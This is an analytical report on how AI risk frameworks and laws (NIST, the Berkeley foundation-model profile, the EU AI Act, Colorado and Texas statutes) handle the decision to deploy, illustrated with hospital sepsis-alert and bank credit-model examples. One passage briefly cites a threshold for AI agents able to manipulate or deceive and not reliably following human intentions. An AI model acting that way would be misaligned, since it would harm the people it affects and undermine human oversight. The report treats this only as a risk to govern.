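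*CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025), which presents a scoring system for AI risks, argues that the NIST framework provides no method for combining risks into an overall score or for comparing one system with another. An organisation therefore cannot use the framework to tell, for instance, whether a chatbot that makes things up is more dangerous than a recommendation system whose performance is slipping.

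This overlooks part of the Playbook. Under Govern 1.3, NIST describes a typical approach, which is to multiply a harm's impact by its likelihood and place the score on a scale. The scale can be as simple as red, amber and green, or it can use simulations. NIST suggests using the same scale for all of an organisation's AI systems, which would let a hospital rank them. The paper also describes the framework inconsistently. It gives the correct four functions in one place, but elsewhere it lists five "pillars" (Map, Measure, Manage, Monitor and Document) and leaves out Govern, where the scoring advice appears.

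Muhammad and colleagues are still right that NIST leaves the difficult part of the calculation to the user. If Hospital A gives each missed case an impact of 1,000 points and each false alarm one point, its five missed cases score 5,000 and its 900 false alarms score 900. But the head of nursing might argue that a false alarm should count for ten points, because nurses who hear too many stop responding. The false alarms would then score 9,000 and become the larger risk. NIST defines residual risk as "the sum of all unmitigated risks", but does not say what units to use when adding them.

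Even an agreed score would not settle whether to deploy the alert. The alert could be the riskiest AI system in Hospital A and still be worth using, because nurses miss many more cases without it. In Hospital B, it could make care worse even if it were the least risky AI system there.

### Why NIST leaves the numbers out

The same example is a good argument for NIST's approach. If NIST had set a national limit of three missed cases a year, Hospital A would have had to leave the alert off and keep missing 40. With a limit of six, Hospital B could have switched the alert on and done worse than its own nurses. Either limit would have led one of the hospitals to a bad decision, and a hospital twice the size would need a different one.

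The framework also has to work outside hospitals. A bank's credit model, for example, may refuse loans to people who would have repaid them, and discrimination law may limit how those errors can fall on different groups. Clinical bodies and financial regulators know far more than NIST about the harms in their fields, and some have legal powers that NIST lacks. NIST therefore defers to the limits they set.

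Numerical limits can also backfire. NIST warns that measurements can be oversimplified or gamed, and that experts do not yet agree on robust ways to measure AI risk. A vendor required to reach 95% sensitivity could do so by making the alert go off for nearly every patient, but nurses would soon learn to ignore it.

These are strong reasons for NIST not to choose the number itself, but much weaker reasons for it not to tell every organisation to choose one, write it down before testing and refuse to deploy any system that exceeds it. That rule would suit a bank as well as a hospital, and NIST's Playbook comes close to it. Industry was also not uniformly opposed to firmer wording. In its comments on the first draft, BSA, a trade association for software companies, asked NIST to clarify that executives should have a role in go/no-go decisions for high-risk systems. The final version of Govern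 2.3 makes executives responsible for decisions about risk but does not mention a go/no-go decision.

NIST also acknowledges that a risk management framework may not yet be "readily applicable" where nobody has worked out how to specify a tolerable level of risk. The Core does not explain what an organisation should do then. According to the copy on myctrl.tools, the Playbook suggests considering a "no-go" if a system's risks are prohibitively difficult to map. That seems the right default for high-stakes uses, although the wording "may be considered" still allows an organisation to deploy.

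### Can a profile supply the missing criterion?

A profile covers a narrower range of systems than the framework does, so it can be more specific about when a system should not be deployed. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California, Berkeley, is one of the more detailed attempts. It adapts the framework for companies that develop large models with many possible uses, such as those behind chatbots.

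The profile's main improvement is to connect risk tolerance to the decision to deploy. Under Map 1.5, developers are to set thresholds for unacceptable risk, and under Manage 1.1 they are to consult those thresholds when making go/no-go decisions, especially before major investments or stages of deployment. Both steps are on a short list of minimum steps for anyone using the profile. A developer could still ignore the profile, but could not properly claim to have followed it after skipping these steps.

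To address the problem of organisations setting their own limits, Barrett and colleagues also say that thresholds should reflect widely shared views of what is unacceptable to users and society, as well as the developer's own tolerance. One example threshold would rule out an AI agent capable enough, for instance at manipulation or deception, to cause physical or psychological harm, if there were also a substantial chance that it would not follow human intentions correctly, in ways the developer could not adequately prevent or detect.

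This criterion could require a developer not to proceed, but the developer still has to interpret words like "substantial" and "adequately". Two companies could look at the same test results and disagree about whether a 2% chance was substantial. Barrett and colleagues allow thresholds to be qualitative, quantitative or both, and do not supply a figure.

Two other passages in the profile would be useful to a hospital. Barrett and colleagues include a policy for approving, conditionally approving or disapproving deployment among the Playbook suggestions they consider especially valuable. They also quote an action from NIST's Generative AI Profile that tells organisations to "mitigate, transfer, or avoid" risks above their tolerance. That list omits accepting the risk, which the Core allows. If hospitals applied the same rule to sepsis alerts, a chief medical officer could no longer accept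 five missed cases when the limit is three.

For models that may have unknown properties, Barrett and colleagues suggest a margin of safety between the worst plausible failure and the unacceptable threshold, as is common in other kinds of engineering. Hospital A's trial included only 40 cancer patients with sepsis, so the alert's true sensitivity for them could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 86%. At 60%, if nurses caught the same share of the alert's misses as before, the hospital would miss about seven cases a year. That is above its limit of six, so a strict margin would keep the alert off, even though the hospital would miss far more cases without it, 40 a year. A margin of safety can make a decision worse if the threshold ignores what happens without the system.

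The Berkeley profile was not written for hospitals, and Barrett and colleagues say that it does not contain all the guidance that particular sectors or applications may need. Even if the vendor had built its alert on a general-purpose model, the profile would not specify how many missed cases Hospital A should allow.

A clinical profile could do better by setting a comparison instead of a numerical limit. It might say that a hospital should not switch on a sepsis alert unless it expects to miss fewer cases than it does now, both overall and among patients at particular risk. Neither NIST nor the Berkeley profile proposes this rule, but it would lead Hospital A to switch the alert on and Hospital B to leave it off, without a national limit. The profile would also have to say whether a hospital may switch the alert on when the difference could easily be chance, as it could between four missed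 cases and five. Hospital C could use the same rule once it had counted the cases its nurses miss today.

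## Do AI laws set a test that a system must pass before it is used?

A profile can recommend a rule for refusing a system, but a law can make one compulsory. The EU's AI Act comes closest to doing this. From December 2027, providers of many high-risk systems will have to test them against thresholds fixed beforehand, and may not sell a system whose residual risk is unacceptable. But in most cases the provider also chooses the thresholds, runs the tests and judges the result. Deployers face no equivalent test. In the United States, Colorado and Texas wrote the NIST framework into law, but mainly as something a company could cite in its defense after a regulator accused it of a violation.

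### The test that providers must run

The Act bans a few practices and classifies some other systems as "high-risk". A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device, or because its purpose appears in Annex III, a list of uses in eight sensitive areas that include education, employment and access to credit. The sepsis alert would probably be high-risk as medical software, and a bank's credit-scoring model would be high-risk because credit scoring is on the list. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) calls this classification "largely static" because it depends on a system's intended purpose and not on measured harm.

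A provider can conclude that a system on the Annex III list does not pose a significant risk of harm, and that the rules for high-risk systems therefore do not apply to it. No authority has to agree beforehand. According to the European Union's 2026 amendment, the provider must still document its reasoning before launch and register the system, and national authorities can ask to see the assessment.

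Article 9 contains the main rules on risk for systems that stay in the high-risk class. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 9*, requires providers to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them (including under foreseeable misuse), take account of monitoring data after launch, and adopt measures to address the risks. These steps are much like NIST's Map, Measure and Manage functions, but they are legally binding.

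Article 9 goes further than NIST's Core on thresholds. Before a system goes on the market or into service, the provider must test it against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. Before testing, the vendor of the sepsis alert might set a requirement of 95% confidence that the alert catches at least 85% of cases. If the alert then caught 90 of 100 cases, it would fail, because its true rate could plausibly be as low as 83%. If it caught 900 of 1,000, it would pass, because the lowest plausible rate would be about 88%.

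A vague statement like Hospital C's "low tolerance for risks to patients" would not satisfy this rule, and a vendor could not properly lower the threshold after seeing the result. But Article 9 gives no figures, so a vendor could set its threshold at 70% and argue that this was appropriate for an alert that only supplements nurses' own checks. Article 9 also does not specify what should happen when a system misses its threshold. If that happened, the vendor would struggle to show that its tests had ensured consistent performance, which the article also requires, but it might still argue that the remaining risk was acceptable.

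That argument would depend on Article 9(5), which requires that the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, be "judged to be acceptable". The article does not specify who makes this judgment. VDE, a German engineering association, reads it as the provider's task, and adds that a provider may not put a system on the market if it finds the overall residual risk unacceptable. So the law, unlike NIST's Manage 1.1, attaches a consequence to the finding, but the company that wants to sell the product makes the finding.

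*Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* tries to give "acceptable" a firmer meaning by linking it to an older principle in safety regulation, that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable". This usually means that a company must keep reducing a risk until the next safeguard would cost far more than it is worth. A vendor that could halve its missed cases by retraining the model for a modest sum could not call the present number acceptable. An outsider could at least check such a claim by asking which safeguards the vendor had rejected and why. Article 9 itself requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is "technically feasible", without mentioning cost, and then to control the risks they cannot eliminate.

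Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Nurses may come to trust the alert and stop checking patients by hand. The vendor can warn against this in its instructions, but it cannot reorganise the ward, so the hospital has to deal with that risk.

One of the Act's bans also depends on evidence. Since 2 December 2026, providers may not market an AI system that can foreseeably and reproducibly produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, unless it has reasonable and adequate safeguards. The European Union's explanatory text describes safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. Whether an image generator is legal to launch can therefore depend on how well its filters work. Here too, the law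 gives no failure rate, so the provider has to decide before launch whether its filters are good enough, and an authority may later disagree.

### Who checks the provider's work

Before launch, the provider has to complete a conformity assessment, which covers Article 9 among other requirements. Sometimes a notified body carries it out. This is an outside organisation that a national authority has designated to test, inspect and certify products. The European Commission's *Article 43* and the 2026 amendment together produce this division of labour:

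| High-risk system | Who assesses it before launch | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as facial recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied the relevant official standards or specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Other Annex III systems, such as credit scoring | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | A notified body or the manufacturer, depending on the product's own safety law | 2 August 2028 |

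The credit-scoring vendor would therefore check its own model against its own thresholds. If medical device law required a notified body for the sepsis alert, the vendor would probably have to satisfy that body, which would review the Article 9 work in the same assessment. This is much closer to the aircraft certificate described earlier, since someone outside the company can refuse approval. The parallel is weaker for biometric systems, because the provider can generally choose its notified body and might look for a lenient one. But if the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public supervisory authority takes the notified body's place.

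After a successful assessment, the provider adds the CE marking. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, defines this marking as the provider's indication that the system meets the requirements. A bank that sees it on a credit-scoring product should not assume that a public official has approved the model.

Providers have some reason to assess themselves, since they know their systems best and there may be too few qualified outsiders. Under Article 43, the Commission can later require assessment by notified bodies in the other Annex III areas, after considering how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether those bodies have the capacity. A provider that assesses its system too leniently also runs a legal risk. The European Union's amendment lets the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, inspect premises, demand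 access to systems, fine companies, and order systems changed, withdrawn or recalled. These powers apply to the systems it supervises, which include many that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. National authorities supervise most of the rest. But for the credit model, this enforcement comes after launch, when people may already have been refused loans they should have received.

The duty to assess also has exceptions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) points to a derogation in Article 46 for exceptional cases.

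Most Annex III systems also have to appear in an EU database before launch. The European Commission's *Article 49* requires providers to register themselves and their systems, and public authorities to register each use. Systems for critical infrastructure go in national registers instead. A public authority must not use a system that it finds is missing from the EU database. This rule is easy to apply and is a barrier to unapproved use. But the provider makes the entry, so registration doesn't show that the system works well enough.

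### What deployers must do

Article 26 contains the main duties of deployers, and the 2026 amendment did not change it. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. It must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose. An employer must inform workers before using a high-risk system on them, and a bank must tell applicants that an Annex III system is involved in decisions about them.

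None of these duties requires the deployer to compare the system with its previous practice. Hospital B, whose specialist nurses miss four cases of sepsis a year, could replace them with a properly assessed alert even though it expects to miss five cases a year with the alert. Article 26 would prevent this only if the vendor's instructions ruled it out, for example by saying that the alert must supplement hourly checks and not replace them. Such an instruction would protect Hospital B's patients more than anything in the article itself, but the vendor might lose sales to hospitals that wanted to save on staff.

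Article 26 has firmer rules on stopping use. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, as defined elsewhere in the Act, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and suspend use. NIST only suggests this. The deployer must still recognise when the danger has reached the legal level, and Article 26 sets no number of missed cases at which Hospital A would have to switch off its alert. After a serious incident, which can include a death that the system caused indirectly, the deployer must immediately inform the provider and then the authorities.

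Article 26 also does not require a deployer to appoint someone who can veto a system. The people a deployer assigns to human oversight need "authority", but this means authority to oversee a system already in use. The European Commission states in its FAQ that the Act does not require companies to have any particular internal governance. Providers of high-risk systems do need a quality management system that sets out who is responsible for what.

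Police use of facial recognition on recorded footage is the main exception in Article 26. Police who use such a system to search for a particular suspect or convicted person need authorisation from a court or from an administrative authority whose decisions courts can review. They must request it beforehand or within 48 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop using the system immediately and delete the personal data linked to the search. They do not need authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the offence.

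This gives an outsider the power to refuse, and a refusal takes effect immediately. But it applies to one investigation at a time, and the stated test is whether the use is strictly necessary to investigate a specific offence, so a judge could grant permission without seeing the system's error rate.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Some deployers must also assess how a system may affect fundamental rights, such as the right not to be discriminated against. The European Commission's *Article 27* applies to public bodies, to private organisations that provide public services, and to anyone who uses AI to score people's credit or to price life and health insurance. It covers only systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. If the sepsis alert is high-risk only because it is a medical device, even a public hospital does not have to do this assessment for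 it.

A bank with a credit-scoring model does. Before first use, it has to describe:

- the process in which it will use the model;
- how long and how often it will use it;
- which groups of people the model is likely to affect;
- the specific harms those people may suffer;
- how staff will oversee the model;
- what the bank will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain.

The list does not include a decision about whether to go ahead, a limit on acceptable harm, or a comparison with the bank's present way of making loans. Suppose the bank finds that the model wrongly rejects 12% of reliable borrowers in one ethnic group and 6% in another. Article 27 would still allow the bank to record the difference, describe its complaints procedure and start using the model, although discrimination law might well forbid this.

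The bank must then notify the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, of the results, using a questionnaire that the AI Office has to design. Article 27 sets no waiting period and does not require anyone to approve the assessment or the bank's decision to proceed, although the authority could investigate after reading the form. Deployers may be exempt from notification when a system has reached the market under the Article 46 exception, which is arguably when an outside reader would be most useful.

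The bank may not have to do much new work. In similar cases it can rely on an earlier assessment or on one by the provider, and since the 2026 amendment it can refer to parts of its existing data protection assessment or copy them in. This avoids duplication, but it also makes it easier to complete the form without thinking afresh about the bank's own customers. Consultation is optional, since the European Commission's *Recital 96*, which explains the article, says that deployers "could involve" representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations.

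Publicity may put some pressure on public bodies. When they register their use of a system, they have to provide a summary of the assessment's findings, according to *Annex II*, a copy of the registration requirements published by the civil liberties group Statewatch. Journalists and campaigners could use those summaries to challenge a welfare office's plans. But for systems in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control, Article 49 requires only the first three items on the list of deployer information, which do not include the summary. Those entries also go in a section of the database that the public cannot see. Private banks do not have to register their use, so people outside the bank and the authority might never learn what the bank's assessment found.

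If the law required approval before use, an authority would need enough specialists to review every school, welfare office and lender that wanted to use a high-risk system, and a long queue could delay useful systems as well as harmful ones. The present rule gives no one the power to refuse permission, but it does require staff to consider before launch who might be harmed, and it leaves a document that a court or regulator can later compare with what happened.

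### The delay and the missing standards

As of December 2026, most of these duties do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union postponed them in July through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The rules for Annex III systems will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Lawmakers said they postponed the duties mainly because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the necessary authorities.

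The standards matter because the Act's requirements are general. A harmonised standard is a technical document that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Providers that follow one get a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities presume they meet the requirements the standard covers. The European Commission says it asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023 to develop standards for high-risk AI, and revised the request in June 2025. The July 2026 amendment still described standards as delayed.

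Most providers can comply without standards, since a standard is only one way to show that a system meets the law. For some systems, a lack of standards leads to stricter checks. A facial recognition company can assess its own system only if it has fully applied a harmonised standard or, where available, the Commission's own specifications. If neither exists, it has to go to a notified body. Some product laws also let a manufacturer skip outside assessment if it follows standards. After the amendment, a manufacturer of an AI product can do so only if it has also applied standards or specifications that cover all of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. When the standards arrive, they will make it clearer how to comply and may reduce the number of systems that an outsider examines.

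It is less clear whether the standards will settle what counts as acceptable risk. VDE says EN 18228, which covers risk management, gives priority to safe design, then to protective measures, and then to information and training for users. That should make it harder for a vendor to rely on a warning in the manual when it could have fixed the model. But VDE says the provider still assesses the residual risk at the end, and mentions no numerical limit.

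The delay will also leave some systems outside the rules for much longer. In general, the Act will apply to a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the start date. The European Union explains that this exemption covers the whole type and model, so one lawful sale before the start date also exempts units sold later. If a vendor sold its first sepsis alert in Europe in July 2028, it could still sell the same alert to private hospitals in 2035 without meeting Article 9, as long as it left the design unchanged. The hospitals would be free of Article 26 as well, because the exemption covers deployers. Medical device law would still apply. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

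The exemption spares vendors the cost of reassessing products that have been in use for years. It also gives them a reason to launch before the deadline and perhaps to delay improvements that would count as significant changes.

### Colorado, Texas and the legal value of following a framework

In 2024, Colorado passed the first broad state law on high-risk AI. The act required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in important decisions, such as those about jobs and loans. Deployers had to run a risk management programme, and the act named the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, a certifiable management standard, as guides to what counted as reasonable. As Dhiman notes, it also recognised both as a basis for an affirmative defence, an argument that can defeat a legal claim if the defendant proves it. To use this defence, a company also had to find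 and fix the violation itself, for example through testing or an internal review.

A legal defence of this kind is different from permission to deploy. Suppose two Colorado banks launch the same credit-scoring model. The first has followed the NIST framework for a year, and the second has never used it. The second bank might already be breaking its duty to run a risk management programme, but it would not have to show anyone a programme before launch. If the attorney general later sued both banks for discrimination, and both had found and fixed the problem, the first would have a stronger defence. Under a licensing system, neither bank could have launched the model until an authority had accepted its evidence.

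The European presumption of conformity lies somewhere between the two. A provider that follows a harmonised standard gets a legal advantage, as the first bank does, but it uses that advantage to show that it has met requirements that apply before launch. A provider that does not follow the standard must meet the same requirements another way. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would not be enough, because it covers how an organisation manages its AI, not whether a particular product meets the Act.

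A judge applying the Colorado defence would have had to decide what it meant to comply with a document that has no compulsory parts. A bank with a file as inconclusive as Hospital C's could have reasonably argued that it complied.

The defence did have a sensible purpose. Without it, a company that tests its model for discrimination creates evidence that others may use against it, so its lawyers might advise against testing. If the company can avoid liability by finding and fixing a problem, it has more reason to test. The defence could improve systems already in use, although it would not prevent a harmful launch.

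Texas adopted a similar idea in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The act mainly forbids certain intentional misuses, such as developing AI to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage people to harm themselves. A company can avoid liability for a violation it discovers through an internal review if it substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised AI risk framework. The profile is a poor fit for a credit-scoring model, but a bank could presumably rely on the main NIST framework instead. Texas does not require companies to follow NIST's guidance before they deploy a system.

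Colorado replaced its 2024 act before the defence in it could take effect. The act's start date had already moved from February to June 2026. After a federal lawsuit challenged the law, the attorney general promised not to enforce it that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. The governor signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. Its sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, said the original "was pretty aggressive", according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*.

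The replacement drops most of the parts that resembled a lifecycle framework. Mondaq's *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* lists among the main changes that risk management programmes and annual impact assessments are no longer mandatory. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the law also removes the affirmative duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. With no compulsory programme left in Colorado, NIST and ISO no longer serve as guides to one.

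The new law applies when automated technology materially influences a "consequential decision" about a consumer. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The attorney general must adopt disclosure rules by the same date, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*, and can seek penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Holland & Knight (2026) lists accommodations for organisations covered by the federal health privacy law and for medical devices regulated by the Food and Drug Administration, so a hospital using a sepsis alert may have less to do than a bank.

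Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes the replacement law's focus as transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review. Under these protections, a borrower who learns that a model influenced a rejection may be able to have a person review it, and might get the loan. But a successful review corrects only that decision, and the bank can keep using the model for other applicants.

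## How do organisations put the frameworks into practice, and what does certification show?

Neither NIST nor most of the laws above put an outsider in charge of a launch, so a bank's or hospital's own procedures largely determine whether anyone can stop one. Larger organisations often use a process of about eight steps. The table applies a composite version to the sepsis alert, though a real hospital might merge or skip some steps.

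| Step | What happens to the alert | Who could refuse it | What could enforce the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Staff add it to the list of AI systems | Usually nobody | IT blocks software that is not on the list |
| Intake form | The head of nursing describes the problem and the proposed use | An intake panel | Purchasing withholds the order |
| Risk tier | The AI team classes it as high-risk | Usually nobody | The form sends high-risk requests to further review |
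| Impact assessment | Clinicians describe who might be harmed | Legal or privacy staff, on legal grounds | IT withholds access to patient records |
| Testing | It runs without showing warnings to the wards | The testers, if they have a veto | An automated check fails if the result misses the limit |
| Review committee | Clinicians, lawyers and IT staff discuss the file | The committee, unless it can only advise | The release software requires its approval |
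| Sign-off | The chief medical officer accepts the residual risk | The chief medical officer | The release software requires a signature |
| Monitoring | Staff count missed cases and false alarms | The manager on duty | An off switch, or a permission that expires |

A mistake in the risk tier can undo most of this, because the tier usually determines which later steps happen. Suppose the head of nursing wants the alert and describes it on the form as a scheduling aid. The hospital may then never assess its impact or send it to the committee. Someone with no stake in the request should therefore check the tier.

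The hospital also has more to lose by refusing at each step. At intake it has spent a few hours on a form, but by sign-off it may have paid the vendor, trained the nurses and announced the project.

### Refusing at the idea stage

The UK's environment department, Defra, explains in *How we score a request* how it assesses incoming proposals to use AI. A panel rates each proposal red, amber or green on eight criteria, including the state of the data, the stability of the process and the consequences of an error. A task with one right answer every time scores red for fit, because Defra expects AI to make it less reliable.

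Defra does not state a pass mark. The panel looks at all eight colours together and may postpone a request, pass it to another team, or take on only the part that suits AI. The most common obstacle is poor data. A flexible process is reasonable for office work, and Defra says almost none of the requests it sees carry a safety risk. If the same process were used for a sepsis alert, it would be unclear whether seven greens could outweigh a red for risk.

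*Making the Right Thing* (2025), a study of how practitioners choose between ideas for AI products, found that those who assessed several concepts side by side rejected some mainly on ethical grounds. But turning down one of several ideas is much easier than turning down a finished product, so the study doesn't show that the same people would have stopped a launch.

### Review committees and the final signature

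According to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, Microsoft organises its work around NIST's four functions and adds a central process for checking, before release, that teams have dealt with the risks. NIST's Core does not include such a process.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) states that, between July 2025 and June 2026, the company supported more than 450 reviews of "Sensitive Uses", its category for higher-risk applications, and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features. The second figure is equivalent to about ten reviews per working day. Reviews are therefore routine at Microsoft, but the count does not show how many products were refused.

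In at least one documented case, Microsoft turned down a California police department that wanted real-time facial recognition for officers' body cameras and dashboard cameras, calling it "premature", according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*. Microsoft says it has also declined other projects that did not fit its standard. Because Microsoft was the provider, its refusal did not prevent the police from asking another company.

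Microsoft also appears to have made a submission to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. In it, the company promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it "cannot sufficiently mitigate", although the company decides what counts as sufficient.

Hospitals provide examples of deployers signing off on AI tools. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* describes how one hospital introduced a generative AI tool for its doctors. The ethics committee classified the project as a practice study, so the hospital could use the tool live without a formal clinical trial protocol. The medical leadership then collectively authorised it. Before the launch, doctors from several specialties saw the tool in a test environment during a one-hour review session.

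The people who approved this tool clearly had the authority to do so. The safeguards were proportionate in some respects, since doctors could choose not to use the tool. But an hour's demonstration is more useful for finding confusing screens than for measuring how often the tool makes mistakes.

Not every hospital has a committee with this role. *Academic medical centers grapple with AI governance* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2024) reports on a study of university-affiliated hospitals. At some of them, one person decided whether to implement a model, with no consistent requirements for evaluating it. One person can refuse a system, perhaps more quickly than a committee can, but the next model may be evaluated differently or not at all.

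*A Practical SAFE-AI Framework for Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises* (2025) proposes a more formal procedure for companies that develop medical AI. Everyone involved, including someone with executive authority, meets to decide whether the work is "good enough" to deploy. If they decide it isn't, they "create updated metrics" and assess the system again. New metrics make sense if the old ones measured the wrong thing, but a company that changes its metrics after every failure will eventually find some that its product can pass. It should therefore have to justify each change to someone outside the project.

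### Software that can block a release

A release pipeline is a series of automated steps that test new software and then install it. A team can configure the pipeline to stop if a test fails, or to wait until a named person approves the release. A model registry is a catalogue that stores each version of a model, often with its test results and a status such as "approved". The team can set the pipeline to install only approved versions.

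Hospital A, which tolerates at most six missed cases a year, could use both. Its pipeline would automatically compare the estimated number of missed cases with six, then wait for the chief medical officer's approval. This would give the hospital a barrier to unapproved use, which NIST's 72 subcategories lack.

However, such a check enforces whatever number someone has entered, and an administrator can often change the number or bypass the check. The hospital would need to log every bypass and have someone outside the project team administer the check.

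A hospital that buys an AI product may have no pipeline to configure, because the product goes through the vendor's pipeline. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals. Of those using generative AI, 85% had tools from third-party developers and 61% had tools from the supplier of their electronic health records, while only 29% had developed their own. The hospital can still withhold the purchase order, the staff logins or the connection to patient records, but these controls may not prevent the vendor from changing a model after it is connected.

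Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes an internal workflow tool that brings together the company's responsible AI requirements and supports the documentation for reviews. A tool like this can show that a document is missing, but it can stop a release only if someone has also connected it to the release pipeline.

Tests are easier to turn into barriers to release. IT Brief Australia reports that Microsoft's newer tools include RAMPART, which turns the findings of red teams (people who deliberately try to make a system misbehave) into repeatable tests. A developer who requires every new version to pass these tests can block any version that still has a problem the red team found.

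### The Defense Department's toolkit

The US Department of Defense's *Responsible AI Toolkit* builds decision points into the lifecycle more explicitly than NIST does. It consists of questions and tools for the teams that develop, buy and use military AI. The toolkit labels some items "GATE", which a team should settle before moving to the next stage.

The US Department of Defense's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* lists seven stages: intake, ideation, assessment, development or acquisition, TEVV, integration and deployment, and use. Intake ends with the item "Decide to Proceed to Ideation". At this point the department tells the team to analyse whether the project is feasible and the data are available, and asks, "Do you have the appropriate approvals to proceed?" The team should already have identified the senior people accountable for the project's ethical,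 legal and safety risks.

This is the only heading in the outline that mentions a decision to proceed, and it comes before anyone has built or tested the system. At the test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) stage, the US Department of Defense asks whether the team has tested the system against hostile attacks, changes in the data and human error, and whether it has the relevant security approvals, but it does not set a pass mark. The headings under integration and deployment cover operational testing, user training, incident response and documentation, but not a decision to deploy.

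The department lets each project set its own thresholds for passing the gates, because the project's staff understand how they will use the system. A system that predicts when a truck needs repair should not have to meet the same limits as one that helps identify targets. The drawback is that the team that wants to pass a gate also sets its threshold. The department planned a later tool to clarify who is accountable for setting and passing the gates.

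A team can also ignore the gates, because the toolkit is voluntary and has no legal or policy authority of its own. In the shortened version, an unresolved gate means only that going further "is not recommended". CDAO, the department's office for digital technology and AI, more recently described the toolkit as a "self-evaluation resource" that is still in development.

The toolkit could still influence binding decisions. The department says teams can reuse the toolkit's documents when they apply for an authorization to operate, the formal permission a federal information system needs before use. They can also use them in reviews under the department's directive on autonomous weapons. In both cases, the power to refuse comes from the authorization or review process rather than the toolkit.

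### What ISO certificates cover

Two international standards, both published in 2023, often appear alongside the NIST framework. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) explains that they have different purposes. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risks, which an organisation can use to decide how to identify, analyse and treat the risks of a sepsis alert. Auditors cannot certify an organisation against it because, as guidance, it contains no requirements.

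ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements, and organisations can be certified against it. It covers the AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and regular reviews through which an organisation runs its AI work. The iTeh Standards catalogue entry *Information technology* lists impact assessments, staff competence, operational controls, monitoring, internal audits, management reviews and corrective action among the standard's subjects. The iTeh Standards entry for a 2026 European edition describes much the same contents.

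An auditor checks whether the organisation has these procedures and follows them. At the hospital, the auditor might read the AI policy, interview the person responsible for it, look at the minutes of management reviews, and ask whether staff fixed the problems that earlier audits found. Auditors normally work from samples, so they might examine the file for a billing tool and never open the one for the sepsis alert.

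Control A.6.2.5 in the standard's annex covers deployment. According to Aviso Consultancy's *AI System Deployment*, it calls for a written deployment plan and "appropriate requirements" that the organisation must meet before launch. The accompanying guidance, as summarised by the consultancy Thamer James, is that the organisation should define its release criteria, record the results of verification and validation, and meet its performance metrics before release.

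This is firmer than NIST's Manage 1.1, which does not connect the decision to a test result. Suppose Hospital B is certified and its plan allows the alert to miss at most three cases a year, but it switches the alert on after a test result of five missed cases a year. An auditor who read the file could report that the hospital had broken its own procedure. But the auditor could not switch off the alert, and the hospital might be able to resolve the finding by raising the limit, without improving the alert.

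The word "appropriate" leaves the choice of requirements mostly to the organisation. Hospital C, with its vague tolerance, might require only that the clinical committee has read the test report. The hospital could meet this requirement whatever the results were. An organisation can also leave out a control from the annex if it justifies the omission.

A certificate is therefore evidence about how an organisation works, not approval of any particular system. It can still be useful to a buyer, because a vendor that keeps proper records is more likely to notice a fault and be able to explain it. A hospital that sees the certificate in a sales brochure should check which parts of the company it covers, then ask for the alert's release criteria and test results.

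### What the surveys measure

It is easier to find out how many organisations have an AI policy than how many have refused to deploy an AI system. In the *AI Governance in Practice Report 2025* (2025), 77% of surveyed organisations said they were "currently working on AI governance", as did 30% of those not yet using AI. An organisation could answer yes even if it had only begun discussing a draft policy.

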